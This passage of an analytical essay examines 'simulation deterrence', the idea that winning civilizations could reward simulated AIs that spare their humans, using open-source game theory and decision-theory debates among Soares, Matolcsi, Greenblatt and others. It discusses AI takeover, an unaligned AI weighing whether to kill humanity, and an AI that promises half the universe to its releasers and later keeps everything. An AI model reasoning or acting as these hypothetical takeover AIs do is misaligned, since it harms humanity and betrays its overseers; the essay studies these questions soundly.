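FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. They designed another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A civilization that reasoned like PrudentBot would give planets only to AIs that would not have spared their humans if they had expected nothing in return.

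FairBot can search for a proof forever, which no real agent can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the length of the proofs it can search, and show that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. A seemingly kinder program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these defect against each other, because a proof of defection is also self-fulfilling.

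A young AI might find proofs more useful than simulations, because checking an argument can be much easier than finding one. A program that tries every possible proof in alphabetical order may need an astronomical amount of time, but it can finish in a fraction of a second if someone gives it the right proof to try first. A proof that cooperation is likely can also be enough. In another version, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with at least a given probability, and if it finds one, it cooperates with that same probability. If that probability is 95 percent, both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time. Similarly, an AI at *p* = 0.1 could rely on a proof that its simulators were more than 90 percent likely to reward it.

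These results have a sound mathematical basis. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens when many such programs meet, including when they see only part of each other's code. The cases it leaves open depend on one unsolved problem: whether a program with limited time can prove that a false statement has no short proof.

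Reading an opponent's code has been harder in practice than the theory might suggest. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analyzing the code was so unreliable that the best-performing programs ignored it.

These programs can read each other's code, and they reward only cooperation that they can verify. Critch and colleagues note that a program written in "spaghetti code" too tangled to analyze gets no reward, even if it would have cooperated. A human civilization would also be very hard to analyze. Oesterheld observes that he may have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but the person has no source code that he could run.

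Critch and his coauthors suggest that human institutions could come closer to this ideal by letting each other's representatives inspect their rules, staff and culture. If each institution is ready to cooperate once it knows the other will, a joint statement that both will cooperate could be self-fulfilling. But an AI in a lost world cannot send a representative to inspect the civilization.

### What the AI's choice has to depend on

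In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues that such bargains can work only if the predictor's action depends at least slightly on what you will really do. The predictor doesn't have to be good at predicting you. But if she fills the opaque box in Newcomb's problem regardless of what you will do, even a functional decision theorist should take both boxes.

Soares applies this to people who are deciding whether to release an AI that has promised them half the universe. They don't fully understand its mind, so they guess that it is 50 percent likely to keep its word. They release it because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than their alternatives. Much later, the AI sees that they would have released it even if it had been planning to cheat, so it keeps everything. To prevent this, the people would have to be able to tell from this particular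 AI's code whether it would keep its promise. Being able to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones in general would not be enough.

In simulation deterrence, the AI has to guess what the civilization will do, and the civilization looks back from a position of strength. If the AI in a lost world spares Earth based on a general impression that humans are honest, its choice fails Soares's condition, because it would also spare Earth if the civilization were going to keep the planets.

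Even an honest agent can lose out if its predictor is weak. A comment on Soares's post quotes an old remark by Yudkowsky that smart players may suffer when others cannot simulate them and wrongly believe they will defect. An honest civilization would be in that position if the young AI could not follow its reasoning and assumed it would defect.

The civilization can more easily make its own choice depend on the AI's, since it watches each simulated AI and rewards only those that spare their humans. But it still has to simulate the right AIs, and a reply beneath the post points out that survivors would struggle to work out which of many possible AIs had killed their counterparts elsewhere. The reply says survivors might still get humans an asteroid in many lost worlds, if the deal had low enough overheads and each side could see enough of the other, but calls this "pretty dicey".

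Soares also considers a plan much like simulation deterrence, in which humans demand half the reachable universe and give simulated copies of the AI 1 percent of it as a reward. He objects that the AI would rather have the whole universe than 51 percent of it. This objection depends on the size of the demand, since an AI that has to give up only one planet can gain more than it gives up. But a smaller demand doesn't help the AI predict which civilizations will give the reward.

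Imperfect prediction can meet Soares's condition. Suppose the AI studies the 330 civilizations that published a pledge and predicts whether each will pay, and that it is equally likely to be right about those that will and those that won't. The table shows how accurate the AI must be before its predictions can change what it does.

| Chance of being simulated (*p*) | Honor rate needed | Choice without a prediction | Accuracy needed for the prediction to matter |
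|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | Takes Earth | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 40% | Takes Earth | 80.9% |
| 0.3 | 23% | Takes Earth | 65.8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | Spares Earth | 58.7% |

Below these levels of accuracy, the AI does the same thing whatever it predicts, so honoring the policy saves nobody. Above them, it spares Earth only if it predicts payment. At *p* = 0.2, an AI that was right 85 percent of the time would spare the humans in 85 percent of cases if the civilization was going to pay, and in 15 percent if it wasn't. At *p* = 0.5, an AI that could not predict at all would spare everyone, so the ability to predict only endangers people, especially those whose counterparts in the won world would not have paid.

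The AI could reach such accuracy only if something in its own world distinguished the civilizations that will pay from those that won't. Suppose a civilization decides whether to pay by a close vote a thousand years after its victory, and the result depends on chance events after its history separated from the AI's. The AI could not work out the result with any amount of computing power. It could only work out that such votes succeed, say, half the time, and would set *h* at 0.5 whether this one succeeded or failed.

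A civilization can therefore have a logical reputation only to the extent that its decision follows from facts and reasoning that the AI also has access to. The decision would be easier to predict if the civilization made it early, for simple reasons, and didn't reopen it. A young AI might follow a short argument for paying even if it could never simulate the people who acted on that argument. But it would also need grounds for believing that they would act on it, because a civilization can have a good argument for keeping a promise and still break it.

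Waiting would improve the AI's predictions, since it could build better computers and study the humans in its power. But as it expands, it becomes more confident that its world is real, which lowers *p*. It might avoid this problem by making a conditional commitment while it is still unsure. It would leave the humans alone for now, and spare them permanently only if it later concluded that the civilization would have rewarded it. This would not earn the reward under Matolcsi's rules, which require the AI to guarantee the humans' freedom for a billion years at the outset. A civilization that accepted the conditional commitment would have to run its simulations for longer and make them convincing to a much more capable AI.

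Without that, the AI is more likely to predict what civilizations of a certain kind generally do than what any one of them will do. A single civilization's decision would then affect the AI's estimate only if the same reasoning determined what the others did.

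## Whether one civilization's conduct counts for the others

An AI in a lost world cannot tell which civilization might be simulating it. Civilizations in many won worlds could build the same simulation, and each decides for itself whether to hand over the planets. The honor rate *h* that the AI uses is therefore an average over all of them, and any reputation they have with it is shared. Each civilization is weighted by its share of the simulations, so one that runs half of them makes up half of the average, and one that runs none has no effect.

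The economist Jean Tirole (1996) modeled group reputations in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. Outsiders deal with members of a group, such as the officials of a country or the workers of a firm, and see each member's past conduct only imperfectly, so they also judge members by what they know about the group. A member who cheats may escape notice while suspicion falls on everyone, so members are tempted to free-ride on the group's good name. Newcomers inherit the group's reputation. If their predecessors were corrupt, outsiders may trust the newcomers so little that honesty isn't worthwhile, and corruption can continue after the people who started it have left.

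Tirole's groups can still earn a good reputation because outsiders see some of what each member does, and a member caught misbehaving suffers personally. But no AI in a lost world catches a civilization keeping its planets, so the civilization faces no such penalty.

Suppose that *N* civilizations run equally many simulations and decide independently. If one of them switches from keeping its planets to giving them up, the true average rate of giving rises by 1/*N*. Among a thousand civilizations, that is a tenth of a percentage point. Only the civilization that switches loses planets, while any benefit is spread over every lost world. If it cares mostly about lost worlds that closely resemble its own, it does better to keep its planets and let others maintain the average. If they all reason this way, none gives up its planets and the average is zero.

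Even 1/*N* is too high an estimate of what the civilization achieves. The AI can at best work out how often civilizations of this kind pay, and a single independent decision gives it no new information about that.

### Civilizations that choose together

The decisions may not be independent. Let *r* now be the fraction of civilizations that reason so alike about this question that they all reach the same answer, and let *q* be the fraction of the others that pay. Then

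*h* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *q* if the like-minded civilizations pay, and

*h* = (1 − *r*) × *q* if they don't.

When a civilization in this group pays, the rest of the group pays too, so the average is higher by *r*, instead of 1/*N*, when it pays than when it doesn't.

The table uses a *q* of 14 percent, the honor rate for civilizations that had published a pledge in the earlier example. It assumes the AI can work out which answer the like-minded civilizations reach. The last column gives the range of *p*, the AI's probability of being simulated, in which that answer decides whether the AI spares Earth.

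| Fraction choosing together (*r*) | *h* if they keep the planets | *h* if they pay | Their answer matters if *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 14.9% | 40% and 42% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 22.6% | 31% and 44% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 57.0% | 15% and 59% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 91.4% | 10% and 88% |

An AI at *p* = 0.1 will take Earth whatever they decide unless *r* is above about 88 percent.

Under causal decision theory, a civilization gets no credit for this shift, because the other civilizations are in other courses of history and nothing it does can affect them. Under evidential decision theory, it gets credit to the extent that its paying is evidence that the others pay. Under functional decision theory, it gets credit if the same reasoning produces all the civilizations' decisions.

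Neither theory gives this credit for every resemblance. Suppose two civilizations both tend to pay because their common ancestors taught children to keep promises. If one of them already knows how its people feel about promises, its final decision adds little evidence about the other, so even evidential decision theory gives that decision little weight. Functional decision theory treats the shared upbringing like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Only civilizations whose answer would change if the shared reasoning came out differently belong in *r*.

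A civilization still has an evidential reason to pay after victory. It doesn't know how many AIs spared their humans in worlds that humans lost, so its own payment can be evidence that more of them did. Parfit's hitchhiker loses this reason once he is safe, because he already knows that the driver rescued him.

### Superrationality in a large universe

Douglas Hofstadter named this way of reasoning *superrationality* in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts his thought experiment. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each answer C or D without consulting the others. Answering C gives every other player $2, and answering D gives the player $5. The letter adds that the organizer chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

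Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D. But each player gets $38 if all twenty answer C and only $5 if all answer D. Oesterheld recommends C, because a player who answers C should expect more of the others to do so too. The players needn't be exact copies. A player gives up $5 by answering C and gains $2 for each additional person who does the same, so C is the better choice if a player who answers it should expect more than 2.5 additional C answers from the other 19, or about 13 percent of them.

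Hofstadter tried a similar game on twenty friends and colleagues, and only six cooperated. So intelligent people who consider the same problem don't automatically reach the same answer, though most of these players had probably never heard the argument for cooperating.

Oesterheld extends the idea to a universe, or a set of universes, so large that many agents in it reason much as we do. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, or she can do something far more valuable by the standards of people elsewhere who also care about art and science. Somewhere else, an art lover surrounded by suffering can do a little more for art or much more to reduce suffering. If they reason alike, each should expect the other to be generous if she is, and when both are generous, both do better by their own standards.

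This kind of cooperation doesn't require the beneficiary to return the favor. Oesterheld argues that we should help agents who can't help us, because our choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can help us but whom we can't help. A civilization that spends resources on the safety of a lost world is in this position, since the people it saves have nothing to give it.

In a large enough universe, a very weak correlation can justify cooperating in Hofstadter's game. With a million other players, your cooperation needs to be accompanied by only three extra cooperators. The shift in the honor rate *h* doesn't grow with the number of civilizations, because *h* is an average. If *r* is 1 percent, *h* shifts by one percentage point whether there are a thousand civilizations or a trillion.

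But a larger universe also contains more lost worlds, and a small shift may be enough to save some of them. Suppose there are nine lost worlds for each won one, and the AIs in them have values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 1 percent row of the table then implies that about 1.7 percent of lost worlds are saved if the like-minded civilizations pay, or about 15 worlds for every civilization that pays. A civilization that cares equally about all lost worlds might think this worthwhile. The number saved per paying civilization would be about the same if only one civilization in a billion paid, provided AIs could follow its decision, but they are more likely to follow an argument that one civilization in a hundred accepts.

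Oesterheld points out that people on Earth usually have other evidence about how those around them behave, so their own choices add less. A civilization in a won world can't observe its counterparts, so its own choice may be the best evidence it has about theirs. However, if it simulated thousands of other civilizations to see what they decide, its own decision would then add almost no new evidence.

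### The child and the firefighter

In the comments on Matolcsi's 2024 post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he and Soares argued about how much credit such a choice deserves. Soares thought that if anyone saved us, it would probably be aliens who met the AI and bought copies of our minds from it, so it would be misleading to say that we had saved ourselves. Matolcsi replied that our decision to pay if we win is evidence that winning civilizations are generally willing to pay, and that in this sense our decision is part of what saves us.

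Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the firefighter may share a little of the same decision procedure, but the child gets almost none of the credit. Another commenter, whose position is close to the causal view, thought the child deserves no credit at all, because credit for a decision belongs to whoever makes it, even if others run the same algorithm.

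Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a far more competent civilization that had split off from ours long ago. He rejected it for civilizations containing genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions he expected to be fairly strongly correlated with ours. In terms of the example, he and Soares disagreed about how much civilizations like ours contribute to the average.

### How rare the survivors may be

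Soares's case that our close counterparts can't save us relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history constantly splits into branches of different weights. An AI that cares about all the branches values a planet in proportion to the weight of the branch that contains it. If the branches in which humans survive have 2⁻⁷⁵ times the weight of those in which they die, the AI would value the survivors' offer of their entire universe less than one star in the branches where humans die.

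Soares chose the number 75 to mark this threshold, not as an estimate. He guessed that if people die in a takeover, the branches where those same people survive are even rarer. Someone who gives humanity an even chance can agree with him, because she may not know whether aligning AI is easy or far beyond us. If it is far beyond us, almost every branch that starts from here ends badly.

If a branch split from ours just before the takeover, its people would care about us and reason like us, but they would almost certainly die too. More survivors come from earlier splits. Soares objected that these survivors would have vastly more lost populations to choose from, and less reason to choose ours. The civilizations most likely to decide as we do may therefore have too little weight to matter, and those with enough weight may reason differently.

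Matolcsi found 2⁻⁷⁵ implausibly small even for branches that split only a few years ago. For example, someone might destroy Taiwan's chip industry with nuclear weapons, which might delay AI long enough for people to solve the problem. He also thought the number was hard to reconcile with Soares's career. Because of illnesses and other accidents, Soares gets slightly more work done in some branches than in others. If these differences barely change the chance of survival, then his work barely changes it either, and he could do more good by buying bednets against malaria.

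Greenblatt put numbers on this argument by supposing that Soares's existence lowers the chance of a takeover by one in ten billion. A single quantum event 35 years earlier could have decided whether someone like Soares was born, so at least one in ten billion of the branches from that time should survive. That is trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. For branches that split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined a few chance events sparing Soares an illness and giving him an extra week of work, which would be worth about one in ten trillion. He called the argument messy because it averages over possible worlds where Soares's work matters a lot and worlds where it doesn't matter.

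Soares answered that an outcome can be worth working on even if it is already physically settled, as long as nobody knows which way. But he agreed that 75 lucky quantum events would very likely be enough to save us if they could start fifty years ago, since they could change who was born. His best guess was that they would not be enough if they started today, though he said he was open to argument. He had meant the number to apply most clearly to people in the last moments before an AI kills them.

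Greenblatt's more hopeful figure is still a problem for the trade. If the survivors have one ten-billionth of the weight of the lost branches, making up for one planet takes ten billion planets, which a single large galaxy could supply. But sparing humans might delay the AI's expansion by a year, which would lose it three galaxies. That is one part in five billion of the reachable universe, by the figures Matolcsi takes from Ord, so the survivors would have to offer twice as much as they could ever own. If their relative weight were one in a billion, they would have to offer a fifth of what they could own.

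### Sharing the risk with strangers

Greenblatt addressed this shortage by including aliens. He imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI. Their inhabitants agree that any planet that keeps control will give the AIs on the others up to a thousandth of its resources in return for sparing their makers. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so each population's chance of dying falls from one half to one eighth.

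Soares objected that the more competent aliens would think a little longer, realize they were safe, and leave the pool, just as people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumor. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have joined at the age of ten, and that updateless agents would keep a deal they would have wanted before they knew how competent they were.

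He added that a pool could work even if most members failed. Among civilizations that looked about as competent as ours, he expected more than one in a thousand to keep control even in fairly bad cases, and he thought that would be enough to rescue the rest. Soares's main worry was that the failures might be too closely correlated for that. If aligning AI is beyond civilizations like ours, almost all of them will fail. Similarity therefore helps simulation deterrence by making civilizations more likely to share a decision to contribute, but hurts it by making them more likely to fail together, which would leave none able to contribute.

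### What Soares conceded

Soares also argued against rescue by distant civilizations on the grounds that they would have to work out which populations had really existed and died. Most of the populations they could imagine never existed. He compared the problem to a gas once compressed into the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its particles today, but very hard to describe one that would return to the corner if time ran backward. Each yes-or-no question that the rescuers can't answer halves what they can offer any real population. If one in a billion branches survived (a factor of about 2³⁰) and fifty such questions remained, the total factor would be 2⁸⁰, and they could not offer any real population a star.

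Matolcsi replied that the AI wouldn't know either. Suppose there are only two AIs, one real and one simulated, with different goals and histories, and neither can tell which it is. Each will give up one planet if the simulated one gets ten in return. The simulators only need to leave the real AI unsure whether it is simulated, so they don't need to copy it.

He made a similar point to a commenter who worried that there might be 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, far too many for any civilization to simulate. Each won world can simulate a few chosen at random, so the civilizations make the whole offer together. An AI that arises in only a tiny fraction of lost worlds will then be rewarded in a similarly tiny fraction of won worlds, and the bargain remains just as good.

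The two men agreed to settle the matter with a $100 bet before judges, but Soares changed his mind while they were drafting the terms, calling part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect." He accepted that simulators could, at least in principle, wait for real aliens in the simulators' territory to build a dangerous AI, and use those aliens as their sample. Even if the simulators guessed poorly about other worlds, AIs should accept the offer as long as the simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs' values didn't differ predictably from those of real AIs.

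Even with this concession, Soares didn't accept that survivors would be common or that our own choice deserved much credit. One commenter objected that an ideal reasoner could distinguish most simulations from reality, and Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool. But he thought this hardly mattered, because civilizations could buy captive populations from any AIs they met.

He also expected many such purchases not to be part of any bargain. When people say they would rescue aliens from a hostile AI, they rarely add "but only if those aliens would have rescued us." Their motive sounds like kindness, though he conceded that the share of civilizations acting from obligation was not vanishingly small. A civilization that pays out of kindness, whatever others do, counts toward *q* but not *r*. It makes AIs in lost worlds more trusting, but our decision to pay is no reason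 to expect that it will pay.

### What would show how large *r* is

Nobody has measured *r*, and evidence that civilizations would often pay is not enough to show that *r* is large. If 90 percent of them paid for unrelated reasons, *h* would be high, but *r* could still be close to zero.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking many separate groups whether a victorious civilization should honor such a promise, then giving some of them a new argument for or against it. If the same argument moved nearly all of those groups in the same direction, that would suggest a large *r*. If they split, as Hofstadter's players did, or gave the same answer whatever argument they heard, that would suggest a small one. Groups that had discussed the question with one another would provide weaker evidence, because civilizations in different courses of history can't communicate.

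How civilizations make the decision also matters. A vote might depend on the personalities and events of the day, while civilizations that left the decision to AIs might reach the same answer if their AIs reasoned in the same way. Researchers could test this by asking AIs that different developers had trained separately. Agreement among copies of one model would be much weaker evidence, unless most won worlds would end up with a similar model.

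Historical evidence could help estimate how much of the average comes from close counterparts. If small accidents often change whether people keep control of a dangerous technology, won worlds may contain many of the same people as lost ones, as Matolcsi expects. If the outcome depends on deeper facts about a civilization, most of the simulators will be strangers, and *r* could be large only if strangers find the same arguments convincing.

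## Whether to carry out the policy after victory

Suppose that humans have kept control, and that their descendants have simulated an AI that spared its humans. The descendants now owe this AI ten planets. Some of them would rather keep the planets, and they offer an argument:

1. An AI in a lost world decides whether to spare its humans partly by estimating the honor rate *h*.
2. It bases this estimate on the evidence it has.
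3. Nothing that a civilization does after its victory is part of that evidence.
4. So nothing that a civilization does after its victory can raise *h*.
5. A civilization has no reason to pay except to raise *h*.
6. So it has no reason to pay.

The argument applies equally to penalties. A civilization that has shut down a thousand simulated AIs for harming people looks no more dangerous to an AI in a lost world than one that has shut down none.

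The opening claim is safe because any AI that the scheme could influence must estimate *h*. The claims about evidence are less clear, because "evidence" can mean only what the AI has seen or also what it can work out. An astronomer in 1900 could predict the solar eclipse of August 1999 without seeing it. The eclipse did not cause her prediction, but she was right because her calculation and the eclipse both followed from the same laws. If an AI could work out a civilization's decision in this way, its estimate would match the decision even though it never saw a payment.

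Whether later acts can "raise" *h* depends on what "raise" means. A payment never causes *h* to increase, so someone who accepts causal decision theory will conclude that paying cannot raise it. Under functional decision theory, paying can still matter, because the AI would have set *h* lower if the same reasoning had led to a refusal.

A civilization often has other reasons to pay. Its people may dislike breaking promises, or they may want later AIs in their own world to trust them.

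The argument does show that a record of past payments can't influence the AIs. An AI that can't work out the civilization's decision learns nothing from the payments, however many there are, and an AI that can work it out doesn't need the record. Only whatever makes the civilization pay could influence either AI.

Suppose that a century after its victory the civilization adopts a rule to reward every simulated AI that behaves. Nobody in a lost world can see the civilization adopt the rule, so the argument applies to that decision too. The rule can help only if the AI predicts that the civilization will adopt it. If the rule follows from an argument that people already knew before the takeover, it hardly matters when the winners vote on it. But a persuasive leader born after the victory does not change *h* by getting the rule adopted.

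### Kavka, Gauthier and Lewis on retaliation

Nuclear retaliation raised the same problem during the Cold War, because a country would retaliate only after its threat had failed to deter an attack. Philosophers were among the strongest critics of the morality of nuclear deterrence, as Kroon (1996) notes in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation expects a sincere threat to work, but a bluff would probably be exposed through leaks or espionage. It knows that retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might create enough fallout to destroy the human race. Retaliating would therefore be wrong. Kavka argues that forming the intention to retaliate would still be right, because it would very likely prevent the attack,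 and then the nation would not act on it.

Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to. Kavka points out that a deterrent intention also affects other people who learn of it, so a nation can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out. But he also argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form such an intention, even if it wanted to. To intend something rationally, you need reasons for doing it, and this nation has reasons only for having the intention.

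Giving away planets kills nobody, so a civilization that intends to reward AIs largely avoids the moral problem. It still has to explain how it can rationally intend to do something it expects to have no reason to do.

Kavka isolated this difficulty in 1983 with his toxin puzzle, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka’s toxin puzzle*. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it, and the money will reach your account hours before you would, so by then you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

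The billionaire also needs a way to detect your intention. Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector and reports that current methods are about 70 to 80 percent accurate for both true statements and lies. If you say you intend to drink and the machine is right 75 percent of the time, you will get the money 75 percent of the time if you mean it and 25 percent if you don't. Sincerity therefore adds $500,000 to your expected winnings. If the machine were no better than a coin toss, sincerity would add nothing. Likewise, a civilization gains nothing from intending to carry out the policy if its intentions leave no trace in the worlds where it loses.

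David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out, so retaliation that would otherwise be irrational becomes rational when it results from a rational intention. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, which we should judge separately. It can be right to form the intention and wrong to retaliate, even if forming the intention causes you to retaliate later.

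Lewis acknowledged a difficulty for this view. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so forming a real intention to retaliate gives you a desire that retaliating would satisfy. He answered that if this desire conflicts with the rest of what you want, satisfying it is rational only in a minimal sense.

Whether the winners agreed with Gauthier or Lewis would matter to an AI trying to predict what they would do. Followers of Gauthier would carry out the policy because, in their view, they had been right to intend to. Followers of Lewis would think carrying it out was a mistake, and would do it only if their ancestors had somehow given them an intention strong enough to override that judgment.

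Lewis thought that the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country had survived, or whether a counterattack might save the rest by destroying missiles that the enemy hadn't fired. Retaliation might serve a purpose, so nobody could know that it would be mere vengeance. The winners in simulation deterrence have no such uncertainty, because they know that nothing they do can cause anyone in a lost world to live or die. The case that Lewis called "completely bogus" would be real for them, unless they had some other reason to carry out the policy. Lewis himself notes that someone who has staked a reputation on retaliating may have an ordinary reason to do it.

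Gauthier (1994) turned to promises of help in *Assure and Threaten*, using a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, and his neighbor will help him only if she expects help in return. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. She is a good judge of sincerity, and he is a poor liar.

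If a farmer judges each act only by what will follow from it, he won't help his neighbor with her harvest once she has helped him with his. He knows this, so he can't sincerely assure her that he will help, and he ends up harvesting alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should choose between whole courses of action, and that the best one he can choose is to give a sincere assurance and keep it. He would do even better by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he can't choose that course, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it.

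According to MacIntosh's 2013 critique in *Ethics*, by 1994 Gauthier had stopped defending the same conclusion about threats. MacIntosh argues that both versions of Gauthier's theory approve the same acts as the ordinary theory, which holds that an act is rational only if it advances the agent's aims.

A farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had harvested alone, while someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it. A civilization that cares only about its own world is like the person whose threat failed, even though it promised a reward, because it got nothing from the promise and would lose ten planets by keeping it. But if it also cares about people in lost worlds, and AIs there spared them because they could tell it would keep its promise, it is like the farmer, because it has already received the help it wanted.

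### Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

Counterfactual mugging is an even closer match. In this problem, a predictor asks you for $100 after a coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have given you a prize, but only if it had predicted that you would pay. For the civilization, the coin toss is the struggle to keep control of AI, and the predictor is the AI in the world where the civilization lost.

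An updateless civilization would follow the policy that looked best before anyone knew who would win. Let *w* be the chance that humans win, and suppose that the AI agrees about *w* and can predict perfectly whether the winners will reward it for sparing Earth. If its world is real, the AI gives up one planet by sparing Earth, so it will do so if the winners give simulated copies of it a total of more than (1 − *w*)/*w* planets. The table shows this threshold.

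| Chance that humans win | Planets the winners give | Average cost, judged beforehand | Earths saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Before the outcome is known, a civilization can expect to give up about one planet for each Earth saved, whatever the odds, because the winners only have to make up for the planet that the AI gives up. If the winners judge the policy by its effects after victory, however, carrying it out means giving up anywhere from one to 999 planets and achieving nothing.

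The winners have to give away more planets for each Earth the policy saves if some AIs would have spared their humans anyway, since they have to reward those AIs too. If nine out of ten AIs that spare their humans would have done so without the reward, the winners give away ten planets for each additional Earth saved, and if all of them would have, the policy saves nobody.

Defenders of paying can add that decision theory is meant to work out in advance how to act. When people think about the mugging in advance, they consider both outcomes of the coin toss, and paying does better on average. Critics call this circular because the average includes a world that you now know is not yours, and they dispute whether that world should count.

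A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma avoids the circularity. The predictor asks you for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases ends up $9,900 richer either way, while someone who would refuse in both cases gets nothing. This gives people in that situation a strong reason to be willing to pay. The winners of simulation deterrence have a weaker reason to carry out their policy, because they get nothing in their own world however faithfully they do so.

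### Objections to updateless reasoning

In the comments on Matolcsi's proposal, Anthony DiGiovanni wrote that he intrinsically cares only about the real world. The usual argument for acting for the sake of unreal worlds is that a rational agent should be consistent over time, and he saw no independent reason to accept that requirement. Wei Dai was puzzled about why someone who cares only about the one real world would ever want to bind his later self, who knows more about which world that is. DiGiovanni replied that the later self has different incentives. Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, gains by being someone who will pay, but once he is at the cash machine, he gains by keeping the money.

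Dai himself no longer fully endorses the updateless theory. He thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows of, but it has many open problems, and he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a replacement.

DiGiovanni's objection has less force if lost worlds are real. If history branches, or the universe is large enough to contain many civilizations like ours, the winners would be making a sacrifice for people who exist, though they would still need to believe in acausal influence. But the outcome may depend on something more like arithmetic than a coin toss. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of the mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is odd, it is odd in every branch of history, and nobody receives the prize for an even one. Likewise, if aligning AI turns out to be easy for any civilization like ours, the winners may learn that there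 were hardly any lost worlds to save, and an updateless civilization might then give up planets for people who never existed.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* attacks this style of reasoning more broadly. In one example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz finds this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A victorious civilization could likewise object that saving people in lost worlds isn't an option. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises that the other accepts.

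He also questions the claim that people who follow the theory do better. Once the blackmailer has made her demand, a person who pays does better than one who refuses. The theory looks good only if we also count the demands it prevents, and even then someone might choose to punish its followers. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist, so it requires him to have them, even though he already exists and will be miserable as a result.

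Schwarz would rather change what people care about than how they reason. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer on purely causal grounds. Similarly, a civilization that disliked breaking promises more than it wanted ten planets would hand them over without considering its influence on worlds it lost. This also avoids Lewis's complaint about implanted desires, if honesty fits with its people's other desires. An AI would then have to estimate how likely its simulators are to have such values, but it wouldn't need to know which theory of rationality they accept.

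Updateless reasoners also have to decide how much of their knowledge to ignore when judging a policy. Carlsmith asks whether they should judge it from a standpoint just before the outcome, in childhood, before birth, or even before they knew basic logic. No one has ever occupied some of these standpoints, and others are unattractive. For example, a person who has left the religion of her childhood may not want her younger self to choose her policies.

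This choice determines how much the winners owe. They owe just over one planet if they reason from a standpoint at which humans had an even chance of winning, and 999 if the chance was one in a thousand. They could use the odds people believed at the time or the odds they calculate in hindsight. An AI in a lost world would have to guess which odds they will use and whether they will hand over what they owe.

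### Whether one generation can bind another

Nelson's "credibility gap", the danger that the winners won't follow through, is only one way a promise could turn out to be irrelevant. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* allows that a friendly AI might run the simulations even if the people then alive objected. In that case, the AI in a lost world should study how the winners' AI reasons and pay little attention to what the people who built the winners' AI promised.

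Matolcsi wanted to commit himself because he expected his feelings to change. Today he is afraid that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice to prevent it. A million years after a victory, with his friends safe, he might see only a bad deal. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self to help those who were less fortunate.

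Dai doubted that this counted as a commitment, because he saw nothing people could do today that would bind them after such a transformation. A child might yell at his future self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures, and the adult would ignore him. Another commenter, Ben Pace, said he had known adults who made such commitments to themselves, but he wouldn't believe most people who said they would keep one.

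Matolcsi thought the example supported him if the child asked for little enough, because a rich adult would usually honor a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. For a billionaire, that is $10. Dai replied that additional money is worth less to us the more we have, partly because we run out of good ways to use it, but that future utilitarians might value every additional galaxy as much as the last. A hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 150 galaxies, by the figures Matolcsi takes from Ord. People who could fill those galaxies with happy lives might not consider the promise trivial. Giving up ten planets would be far easier, but an AI that expected its expansion to be delayed for a long time might demand galaxies.

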